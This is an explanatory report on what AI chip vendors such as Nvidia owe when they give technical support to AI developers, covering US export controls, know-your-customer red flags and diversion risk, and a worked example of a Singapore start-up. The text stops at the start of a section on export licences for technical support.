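# What chip vendors owe when they support AI developers: duty of care and diversion risk

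## What chip vendors do for AI developers, and which rules apply

Companies that sell AI chips usually help customers use them. This raises the question of what a company owes when, for example, its engineers make a customer's training run cheaper and an army later uses the resulting model. The company may not have known the army was interested, may have known and helped anyway, or may have deliberately avoided finding out. US export law treats deliberately avoiding the knowledge much like having it.

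*Vendors* are companies that design and sell AI chips or the servers that house them. Nvidia is the largest, and AMD is a smaller American rival. Their customers include *developers*, companies that train or adapt AI models, from start-ups to large laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Technical support* means any help in using the chips, from a public manual to an engineer who works on a developer's training code. American rules matter most here because the leading vendors are American and because US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country.

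### Why chips need software and expertise

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits a body of examples. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and a computer can do many of the multiplications at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can handle a great many calculations at once, compared with only a few on a conventional processor, which is why GPUs became the standard hardware for training advanced models, as Hong (2026) explains in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes installations in which a network connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs so that they work as a single computer (NVIDIA, 2026).

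Buying the chips fixes only how much work they could do. A GPU stands idle while it waits for data from memory or for results from other GPUs, and badly arranged code makes it wait a lot. The useful work that a group of chips delivers per second is roughly

N × P × u

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each, and u is the share of that peak that the software actually reaches. A vendor's engineers mostly try to raise u, or to cut the amount of work that the training run needs in the first place.

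US export controls count N and P. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, rates a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. *Aggregate TPP* is the sum over a group of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, equates 12 million aggregate TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

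Suppose, with invented percentages, that a developer runs 750 H100s at 30 percent of their peak, and a vendor's engineers raise that to 45 percent. The developer now gets the output that 1,125 chips would have given at the old rate, but the aggregate TPP is still 12 million. Much of the difficulty with technical support arises because it can substitute for additional chips without changing the number that BIS uses to decide how much computing power is too much.

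### Five levels of support

The table sorts support by how closely the vendor works with the customer, since that largely determines what the vendor finds out.

| Level | Help | What the vendor usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public documentation and free software | Very little about any one user |
| 2 | Start-up programmes with training, credits or introductions | The company's name, country and line of business |
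| 3 | Engineers assigned to a customer's code | The design of the training run, the size of the cluster, often its location |
| 4 | Joint design or distribution of a customer's model | The design of the model and the buyers it is meant for |
| 5 | Investment in the customer, or financing of its purchases | Owners, accounts and business plans, though not necessarily any code |

Chip vendors reach the most people through free software. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2006, and says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other tools. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. Nvidia also releases its own open models, including Nemotron for AI agents and Cosmos for robots and vehicles, so that developers can adapt a working model instead of starting from scratch.

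Nvidia's start-up programme, Inception, is free to join and has tens of thousands of members. One recent entrant is Linghe Shuzhi, a Hangzhou company that has built AI "digital employees" for factories since 2024. Caijing's *灵核数智加入NVIDIA初创加速计划* (2026) carried its announcement that joining would give it access to technical resources, professional training and help with marketing. The product is unremarkable, and nothing suggests that the firm misuses the programme. But China, like Russia and Iran, belongs to *Country Group D:5*, the list of countries under a US arms embargo in the *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), which BIS administers. Nvidia needs the US government's permission to ship its best chips to Hangzhou, but it can still enrol a Hangzhou company in Inception.

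In India, Nvidia starts working with developers even earlier. Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia εντείνει την παρουσία της στην Ινδία, στοχεύοντας startup Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* describes its partnership with Activate, a $75 million venture fund that plans to back 25 to 30 AI start-ups and give them privileged access to Nvidia's expertise. Through some of its Indian partnerships, Nvidia seeks out founders who have not yet set up a company. At that stage a vendor has hardly anything to check, because there are no owners, customers or products.

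Vendors can also support customers individually by assigning engineers to them. Nvidia employs "solution architects", who help cloud companies arrange their hardware and software for training large language models. They also help developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt) train and fine-tune these models more efficiently. In describing this work, Nvidia does not give the team's size, only that more than 80 percent of its roughly 42,000 employees hold technical roles. It lists the solution architects under sales and marketing and calls much of their work "pre-sales assistance", which suggests that the help is meant to generate sales.

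A vendor that works jointly on a customer's model helps develop the product. In November 2025 Nvidia and Anthropic announced that they would collaborate on design and engineering (Fortune, 2025). The most contested example is Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports a January 2026 letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote that Nvidia had helped co-design DeepSeek's model and proposed offering it as an enterprise product. Distribution may soon matter more than design. According to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026), Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, for about $13 billion, and the deal should close in 2027. Nvidia would then be distributing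 models from many developers it has never dealt with.

Investment and financing have grown fastest. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia valued its stakes in private companies at $65.5 billion, up from $22 billion in January. Infobae also reports that Nvidia spent $58 billion on listed and unlisted shares in the first nine months of its financial year, up from $5 billion in the same months a year earlier. Nvidia has backed nearly 350 start-ups since the end of 2023, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook, which tracks venture capital.

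Guarantees come to another $118 billion. Of that, $105 billion is the most Nvidia could pay on one data centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant, and it may never pay any of it. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*, reports that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or otherwise misses its payments. Nvidia then generally covers the gap between a minimum value for the lease and whatever the landlord recovers by reletting or selling, and OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia. OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus for Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*, describes a different scheme for smaller customers. Companies that rent out AI computing power can obtain Nvidia's chips without paying the full cost upfront, and Nvidia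 takes a share of what the chips later earn.

A vendor can deal with one customer at several levels at once. Nvidia, for example, is both an engineering partner of Anthropic and a shareholder in it. To work out what it owes such a customer, or what it should know about that customer, a vendor has to combine what its engineers have seen with what its investment team has read, which will not happen automatically in a company of 42,000 people.

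### Why vendors give the help

Nvidia describes its reason for supporting developers as a "flywheel". Good software attracts developers, who write new algorithms that open new markets. Those markets put more Nvidia chips into use, and the larger base of chips attracts more developers. Nvidia's chips are compatible across generations, so code written for this year's chip will run on next year's, while moving to a rival's chip takes new work. The company also says that good design support encourages customers to adopt its next generation of products.

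Chip vendors also learn from the developers they support. Nvidia's engineers and marketing staff meet important software developers partly to find out what those developers need from the product and to solve their technical problems. A bottleneck that a laboratory hits this year can therefore shape a later chip or library, so the vendor can benefit from its support even when it describes that support as a favour.

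Investment follows the same reasoning. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, justified the company's stakes in its partners by their demand, the business they bring, the expected returns and "the ecosystem they build on Nvidia's platform", Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) summarises PitchBook's analysis that Nvidia does not mind which AI laboratory wins as long as the laboratories buy its GPUs. The investments are also partly defensive. OpenAI still trains on Nvidia's chips but has released its own chip for answering users' queries, and Google and Amazon already rent their own chips to outside customers.

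Critics call the pattern circular financing because the vendor's money helps create demand for its own chips. When reports appeared in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, its shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day, according to Hong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the description and says the company is securing long-lived infrastructure. Investors worry about a crash, but the vendor's conflict of interest matters more to the question of what it owes. The vendor must decide whether a customer's answers are good enough, and if it holds shares in that customer or a claim on its revenue, it loses money by turning the customer away.

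Export controls do not remove this motive. NVIDIA complains that its exclusion from China's data centre market has helped its competitors build larger communities of developers. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports Huang's view that sales to China keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology, while bans push Chinese rivals to improve. Whether or not that is good policy, it gives a vendor a commercial reason to keep Chinese developers on its software even while it cannot sell them its best hardware.

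### Ordinary commerce, or a share in the result

One view is that helping customers use AI chips is no different from helping them use other complicated equipment. A machine tool company will send a fitter to set up its machines, and nobody thinks the fitter makes the customer's products. Similarly, the techniques that speed up a training run are the same whether the model will translate letters or plan artillery fire, and a vendor that fixes a memory bottleneck contributes nothing to the model's purpose. On this view, vendors also could not supervise 7.5 million programmers. If a vendor refuses to help, the customer can turn to another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, about whose customers the US government will know less.

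The opposing view starts from the reason for the controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised its chip rules, it explained that advanced AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. If the danger lies in the model, then raising a cluster's output by half adds about as much danger as shipping 50% more chips. The vendor also chooses whom to help, and it profits when the customer grows. Several members of Congress now talk about Nvidia in these terms. The Korea Times reported that House committee chairs have demanded answers on the company's "role in allowing dangerous PRC actors to access our most advanced chips".

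Neither view fits all five levels. The machine-tool comparison works well for manuals, free software and most start-up programmes, where the vendor gives everyone the same thing and learns little about anyone. It fits joint design poorly, because the vendor shapes a particular product for a particular company and can easily ask who will buy it. Engineering support falls between these and is harder to judge, because an engineer may know a customer's training code well without knowing what the model is for. The easy cases differ from the hard ones in how specific the help was and in what the vendor knew or could easily have learnt. Many export-law prohibitions depend on the vendor's knowledge.

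### The vocabulary of export control

An *advanced computing chip* is one powerful enough to fall under the US export controls on AI hardware. To send one to a restricted place or customer, a vendor needs a *licence*, BIS's permission for an export or activity that the EAR otherwise forbid. A licence may be required because of the item and its destination, or because of the recipient or the purpose. Exports to organisations on BIS's *Entity List* need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The EAR also tightly restrict *military-intelligence end use*, meaning use by or for the intelligence arms of certain foreign armed forces, a narrower category than use by an army as a whole.

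The EAR can restrict what a *U.S. person* does even when no chip is transferred. A U.S. person is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a US company, or anyone in the United States. These restrictions matter for technical support because it often consists only of an engineer's time.

Under the EAR, *knowledge* includes actual knowledge and also awareness that something is highly probable, a point the law firm Jones Day stresses in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An enforcer can infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a solution architect notices that a customer's job logs mention a military institute, and a manager tells the architect to stop reading the logs, the instruction does not protect the company. It is evidence that the manager saw what the logs probably meant.

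*Diversion* is the passing of a controlled item, or of its use, to a person, place or purpose that the rules or the licence did not authorise. Vendors guard against it with *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. A *red flag* is a fact about a transaction that suggests diversion, such as a customer's refusal to say who uses its data centre, and the vendor must resolve it before going ahead. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments to China with a fake company's name, according to The Korea Times. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of routing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, was both a customer and a cloud partner of Nvidia.

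*Remote access* is the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. Lawyers long thought that it was largely outside the controls. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships the user no commodity, software or technology, and so provides a service that the EAR do not cover. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this meant that in the mid-2020s a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

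The controls began in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, and limited U.S. persons' support for certain Chinese chip and supercomputer work. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and it published five new red flags. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded it in a new rule that extends the controls to remote access (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

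### Where a vendor's obligations come from

Export control is the strictest source of rules because it can forbid support outright. It can also slow down support that is permitted. NVIDIA warns its shareholders that licensing makes technical support before and after a sale "more cumbersome and less certain", and that licences may set conditions on how customers install, maintain and use the products.

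Other countries apply their own laws to the same conduct. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, but its authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged false declarations about server purchases. Two governments may therefore question a vendor about the same shipment.

The contract between a vendor and a developer sets how much engineering time the vendor provides, who owns the improvements, how confidential code is handled, and when either side may stop. Export controls can stop a vendor from meeting its obligations, for example when it has promised years of maintenance to a customer it can no longer lawfully serve. NVIDIA lists an inability to honour warranties and extended service obligations among the ways the controls could harm it. A contract can also extend public rules down the supply chain by requiring a buyer to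 make checks that the vendor cannot.

People outside the contract have to rely on negligence law. A negligence claim requires a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Breaching it can lead to damages. A vendor's duties under the EAR are much more certain than any duty of care to strangers injured by a customer's model.

Voluntary standards fill some of the remaining gaps. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also promised to keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery, and to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board. Fleet Intelligence still covers only a little over 100,000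 data centre GPUs, fewer than one of the largest installations can hold. The measures also deal almost entirely with where the chips are and who can reach them. A location check will not detect an engineer in California tuning a customer's training code, because no chip moves.

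## Checking a customer before selling or helping

A vendor has the most control over its chips and its engineers' time before it agrees to sell or help. Two BIS texts guide the checks it makes at this stage. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, usually called the "Know Your Customer" guidance, dates from 1996 and covers exports of every kind. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, covers only AI chips and the servers that contain them.

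### The check, step by step

The vendor needs five facts: who the customer is, which company ultimately owns it, who will use the chips, where the chips will run, and for what purpose. For example, a distributor in Dubai might order servers for a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur whose parent is in Shenzhen, and the cloud company might rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. A vendor that records only the distributor's name would not know about the cloud company, its parent, or the laboratory.

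Ownership matters because the 2023 licence requirement applies to buyers outside China, such as those in Singapore or Malaysia, if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling exporters to keep applying for licences. Some in the industry may have assumed that the requirement lapsed when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

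BIS's 2025 guidance also lists the information a vendor should collect. The customer gives its name, address, website, line of business and role in the deal, and a new customer adds a copy of its business licence. The customer states whether it will use the chips itself, hold them as stock, resell them (and to whom) or rent out their computing power. It gives the delivery and installation addresses and the headquarters of its ultimate parent, and the same headquarters details for the end user if the end user is a different party. A cloud company also attests that it is not providing access for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Every customer promises to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers, and a named person signs. BIS offers the list as an addition to a vendor's existing checks, so a vendor that already has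 a good form can keep using it.

With the answers in hand, the vendor works through the following steps.

1. Compare the answers with the red flags and with one another. A telephone number in one country for an end user in another is a typical mismatch, and a refusal to answer may itself be a red flag.
2. If there is a red flag, ask about it. If there is none, the vendor can rely on what the customer has told it and repeat that in its export documents.
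3. Read the whole file again with the new answers in it, and decide whether they explain the red flag.
4. If they do, go ahead. If a concern remains, either drop the deal or send BIS all the relevant information, normally as a licence application, and wait.
5. Keep the file, including the reasons for the decision.

Record-keeping is one of the steps that BIS sets out for exporters in Part 732 of the EAR, and it is easy to do badly. A file that holds only a signed form proves only that somebody signed it. If investigators arrive three years later, they will want to find out what the vendor knew when it decided. For that purpose, a two-line note is more useful than a long questionnaire: "Customer shares a building with a company on the Entity List. Landlord confirmed 140 tenants; no common directors."

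### What the red flags are meant to catch

The general list opens with signs that apply to any product. The buyer will not say what the product is for, offers cash where most buyers would want financing, or wants a machine without knowing what it can do. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Another sign is that the customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance, presumably because a buyer who plans to ship the machine elsewhere does not want a technician to see where it ends up.

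Going by this last sign, a customer that asks for an engineer is, if anything, a little less likely to be a reseller, because a reseller has no training code to tune. But the request is no evidence that the customer won't keep the chips and train a model for an army.

By January 2026 the list had grown to 29 entries, and most of the newer ones concern the chip industry. Four of them bear directly on service work:

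- a request to service or upgrade an item that probably never had the licence it needed;
- a request to service an item that a third party has altered, since export, for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence;
- a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List;
- a new customer that wants a product or service the vendor designed for a company now on the Entity List.

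Support engineers are best placed to notice when an old customer returns under a new company name, because they may recognise its cluster design or chief scientist. A search of official lists would miss this connection.

The 2025 guidance adds eleven red flags for AI chips. They fall into four groups.

| What the vendor needs to find out | Red flags | What they should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer buy such chips before the controls began? | It bought none before October 2022; or it bought some, and far more since | Companies that started or expanded in order to buy for someone else |
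| Is it a real business? | A home address for an order too large for personal use; little or no presence online, or troubling differences between its English and other websites; an end user whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US government blacklist | Shell companies, and blacklisted companies under new names |
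| Where are the chips going, and who owns the buyer? | An unknown installation address or parent company; a recipient, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, with no plausible use for so many chips; a buyer in a country for which the chips need a licence | Shipment through third countries, and hidden Chinese ownership |
| Can the chips run there, and for whom? | A data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space; a cloud company that cannot confirm its users have no headquarters in China | Data centres that exist only on paper, and rented access |

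The two red flags in the first row match far more customers than the others do. One matches any customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other matches any older customer whose purchases have since risen significantly. Together they leave out only older customers whose orders have not grown much. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls began, and demand for AI chips has soared since then, so the two flags now match most honest buyers, at home and abroad.

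BIS also lists seven due diligence actions for new customers and cloud companies, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mainly of US allies. Three of the actions are to check when the company was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its business fits the order. A furniture seller that orders 200 servers would fail the third check even if its paperwork were in order.

Two more steps put the customer on notice. Before doing business, the vendor tells the customer that the chips fall under the EAR and would need a licence for certain countries. It then asks for a certificate that names every party to the deal, states the intended use, and commits the customer not to pass the chips on for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. A determined liar will sign the certificate, but an honest middleman learns the rules from it and a dishonest one can no longer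 claim ignorance.

The remaining two actions concern the data centre. The vendor asks the data centre, not only the customer, to state in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS recommends that the vendor then visit or send an independent auditor. It also asks for extra scrutiny of data centres that can support more than 10 megawatts of such servers, because they could rent out a great deal of computing power for training. These actions are probably the hardest to get around, because faking a substation is much harder than registering a company.

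### How far the guidance binds a vendor

Under BIS's general guidance, exporters have "no affirmative duty" to verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the EAR. BIS also writes that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". BIS (2004) proposed deleting that sentence and making the red flags part of a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect an exporter who followed them. The sentence was still in place in January 2026. A vendor that carries out every step in the guidance therefore has good evidence that it took care, but no guarantee of protection.

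Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the 2025 guidance is not a regulation either. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* describes it as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks by threatening more enforcement.

The threat works through the EAR's broad definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. Once a red flag appears, the vendor has a duty to look into it. If the vendor cannot explain the red flag and sells anyway, BIS may treat it as having known. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think that an ignored red flag could be enough for an enforcement action, and that poor checks could increase the penalty. Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, expects BIS to build future cases on the "high probability" part of the definition.

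A vendor cannot avoid liability by choosing not to learn how a customer will use its product. BIS calls this *self-blinding* and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to ask customers not to discuss what the product is for. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. BIS therefore expects firms to have a clear way for employees to report doubts to a senior official, and it warns that lacking one could itself look like self-blinding. At a chip vendor, the employee with doubts may well be a solution architect who has never met the sales team.

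The Entity List imposes strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025). A vendor that ships to a listed company without a licence therefore breaks the law even if it does so unknowingly, and its ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. In September 2025 BIS extended this rule to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It also added a red flag that requires a vendor that knows a customer has a listed owner to determine the size of the owner's stake. BIS then suspended this red flag until 9 November 2026, so a vendor should confirm its current status before relying on an older checklist.

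Banks, by contrast, have a general duty to check their customers. Under a US Treasury rule in force since 2018, a bank that opens an account for a company must generally identify and verify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who controls it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. The bank does this whether or not anything looks wrong. No equally general rule covers chip sales, but BIS can make checks binding, as it did for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November 2026 rule on remote access goes in the same direction for vendors that supply foreign data centres. If a data centre fails to provide enough information, the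 vendor is now presumed to have "knowledge".

### Did the law require Nvidia to know its buyers?

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about Nvidia chips that had reached China. Huang's defenders said that nobody at Nvidia could have known that customers were reselling them. Geraghty (2026), in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, disputed this the next day, arguing that the law requires companies to ask questions, verify information and refrain from suspicious deals. The article links to BIS's Know Your Customer guidance as its authority.

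This overstates the general rule. Under the guidance Geraghty cites, an exporter has no duty to verify until a red flag appears. The claim also conflates who the buyer is with what the buyer does later, although the law treats the two differently.

Geraghty is close to right about the buyer's identity. A vendor that ships to an Entity List company without a licence is liable whether or not it knew, and a licence requirement that depends on a Chinese parent still applies if the vendor failed to look for one. In practice a vendor has to find out who is buying, even though no rule requires it to run a particular check.

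Huang's defenders were talking about resale, which is a different matter. The vendor's liability for resale depends mostly on its knowledge, so the main questions are whether there were red flags and what the vendor did about them. The date of the sale also matters. Since May 2025, nearly every new buyer of AI chips has matched at least one of BIS's red flags, so a vendor that takes the list literally has to question almost everyone. For earlier sales, BIS's guidance offered only the general list. Geraghty's description therefore fits a chip sale in 2026 much better than one in 2023. Geraghty's article does not discuss whether the file on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the hearing, contained red flags.

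Nvidia's own defence has a gap as well. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and identifies red flags. He also said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China, or would do so. But belief is not the legal test, because a company can sincerely lack a belief when nobody has put the facts together, and the EAR allow an enforcer to infer knowledge from conscious disregard of known facts. When Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked about Nvidia's rapid growth in Singapore, Huang answered that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do", and McCormick replied, "Were you even trying?", as WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports. Huang's answer is true but does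 not settle much, because the guidance asks only that a vendor follow up what it does come across.

### A start-up in Singapore asks for 512 chips

Suppose a company founded in Singapore in 2024 asks an American vendor for 512 Nvidia H200 chips, enough to fill 64 eight-chip servers, and for an engineer to help with its training code. The company says it is building a speech model for South-East Asian languages.

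A vendor cannot rely on its own judgement alone when selling advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for these countries, which BIS considers unusually exposed to diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, but the vendor must then report each month who received what. The check on the parent company therefore comes first, because it determines whether the vendor files an application or a report. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the destination country controls its own exports, as National Law Review notes.

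The vendor still has to do its own check, if only because the application needs the facts from that check. The start-up was founded in 2024, so it matches the red flag for companies that bought no advanced chips before October 2022. BIS also tells vendors to look at the incorporation date, but the vendor should count the two as one fact, since a company founded in 2024 could not have bought chips before then.

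How much should that fact worry the vendor? Let b be the share of new customers who divert, d the share of diverters who show a given red flag, and h the share of honest customers who show it. The chance that a customer who shows the red flag is a diverter is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × h)

The percentages in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. Of 1,000 new customers, 20 (2%) divert chips and 980 do not. One red flag, having bought nothing before October 2022, applies to 95% of diverters and 80% of honest customers. A more specific one, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, applies to 60% of diverters and 5% of honest customers.

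| Red flag | Diverters who show it | Honest customers who show it | Chance that a customer who shows it diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases before October 2022 | 19 | 784 | 19 / 803 = 2.4% |
| Data centre cannot confirm its power supply | 12 | 49 | 12 / 61 = 20% |

The start-up's youth raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.4%, while the power supply raises it to about 20%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of d to h. Diverters are only about 1.2 times as likely as honest firms to be new buyers, but on these assumptions they are 12 times as likely to name a data centre that cannot run the chips.

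A 20% chance is not ordinarily a "high probability", though BIS attaches no number to the phrase. At this stage the red flag gives the vendor a reason to ask, and the answer matters more than the red flag did. Suppose that 90% of the honest firms can explain the red flag, perhaps with a letter from the electricity supplier, and that 30% of the diverters can produce something equally convincing. Among the 61 customers with this red flag, about 8 diverters and 5 honest firms will then fail to explain it, so a customer who fails has about a 63% chance of being a diverter. This is a good reason for the law to treat an unexplained red flag so much more severely than a red flag alone.

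In the same calculation, 8 of the 20 diverters do not show the specific red flag, so a clean result lowers the estimated chance that a customer is a diverter only from 2% to a little under 1%. The vendor also cannot simply multiply the effects of several red flags together, because the flags may share an innocent cause. For example, a company may have both a thin website and a virtual office because it is young.

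In this case the vendor should spend little time on the founding date, because the start-up can address it by showing who its founders, investors and staff are. It should focus on the building. At roughly 10 kilowatts a server, the order would draw around 640 kilowatts, and the data centre can confirm in writing that it has set that much aside for this tenant. The vendor should also ask whether the start-up will rent out spare capacity, because that would make it a cloud company with customers of its own to account for. The engineer's first call with the start-up is part of the check, because a team that has really been training speech models can talk about its data and its failed runs, and a front company will struggle to do so.

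### Help without a chip order

Now suppose the same start-up rents its 512 chips from a cloud company and asks the vendor only for the engineer. Because the start-up places no order with the vendor, the vendor receives no end-user certificate, installation address or letter from the data centre. The cloud company may have checked the start-up, but the vendor may not have seen the result. The vendor's compliance staff may not know the customer exists, even though its engineer is about to learn how the customer's model works.

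The EAR restrict some support by U.S. persons even when no chip changes hands. BIS's due diligence actions apply to new customers involved with the "export or use" of advanced chips, which, read broadly, includes a start-up that rents them. But most of those actions presuppose a shipment. The most relevant general red flag concerned companies that provide computing services to help train certain advanced models for foreign customers, but it relied on a control on model weights that BIS removed in November 2026.

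Vendors' programmes have few entry requirements. To join Inception, Nvidia's start-up programme, a company must employ at least one developer, have a working website, be incorporated and be less than ten years old, according to NVIDIA's *For Startups Building What's Next in AI*. None of these conditions concerns who owns the company, where its computing power comes from or what its model is for. A shell company with a website and one programmer could meet all of them. The age limit also favours the young companies that BIS asks vendors to examine more closely.

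Some types of company cannot join Inception, including consultancies, cryptocurrency firms, cloud providers and resellers, according to one applicant's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Inception application auto-blocked*. Excluding cloud providers and resellers keeps out the businesses best placed to pass chips on, although nothing suggests that Nvidia had export control in mind. Members get more than training. Enterprise Ireland, the Irish government's agency for supporting businesses, advertises the programme to start-ups as offering direct access to Nvidia, preferred pricing on GPUs and cloud credits. Members that use the discount to buy chips will go through the hardware checks, but those that spend their credits on rented chips may never go through any of the vendor's checks.

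A vendor could close most of this gap by asking four questions: who the customer's ultimate parent is, whose chips the model will train on, where those chips are, and who will use the model. It could ask about the parent when a start-up joins a programme, and ask the rest before an engineer opens the start-up's code. It would not need to question everyone who downloads a manual. The answers need not lead to a refusal. Nvidia openly enrols Chinese companies in Inception, and a vendor that knows a member's parent is in Hangzhou can keep offering the member public courses while sending any request for an engineer to its export lawyers.

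### The cost to small firms

The obvious objection to these checks is that they burden honest customers, especially small ones. Unlike a large developer, a five-person start-up has no legal department, so its founder fills in the forms while a training run waits. In the worked example, 784 of the 803 customers who matched the weaker red flag were honest. Some of BIS's other signs, such as a virtual office or a thin website, also describe many real start-ups. Ownership checks take effort too. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing "Affiliate" Rule* (2025) reports that when BIS extended its lists to subsidiaries that year, it acknowledged that companies might need more time and compliance resources, especially where ownership is opaque. The official screening list does not show the unlisted subsidiaries, so a vendor has to buy that information or find it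 itself.

Small firms already run into trouble with much simpler checks. The forum post came from Lernex, a Colorado company whose Inception application the portal blocked immediately. Support staff told the company three times that an application needs separate contact details for a developer and a business executive, so solo founders cannot join. According to the post, the published criteria did not mention this.

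The objection is a good argument against bad checks, but a much weaker one against having checks at all. A genuine start-up already has incorporation papers, a list of shareholders and a contract with a data centre or cloud provider. It can hand these over in an hour if the vendor asks for them once, says in advance what it wants, and has a person look at cases that the software rejects. Lernex's experience also shows that a vendor can build a check into its portal when it cares about the answer. If Inception can reject an applicant for not having a second contact, it can also ask for the name of a parent company.

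Vendors can also save honest customers time by giving red flags different weights. A short explanation should be enough for a 2024 founding date, which is a weaker sign than a missing power supply. Treating the two as equally serious would mean 803 long inquiries per 1,000 customers instead of 61, and staff with that many to do would soon do them carelessly.

The reply works less well for small vendors. Nvidia can afford ownership databases and site visits in Johor, but a company that assembles a few dozen servers a month may not be able to, and the same rules apply to both. The smaller company may reasonably decide to sell only to customers it can visit. No vendor can do much about the wait for a licence, which for the start-up in Singapore is likely to be longer than any delay caused by the vendor's own questions. The vendor can at least avoid adding to the wait by having the parent company,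 the data centre's letter and the intended use on file before it applies.

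## Deciding whether technical support needs an export licence

Once a vendor knows its customer, it can work out whether the support it plans to give needs a licence. Usually it doesn't, because the EAR mainly control *items*, meaning goods, software and technology, and an engineer's labour is not an item. For years, BIS applied the same reasoning to rented computing power.

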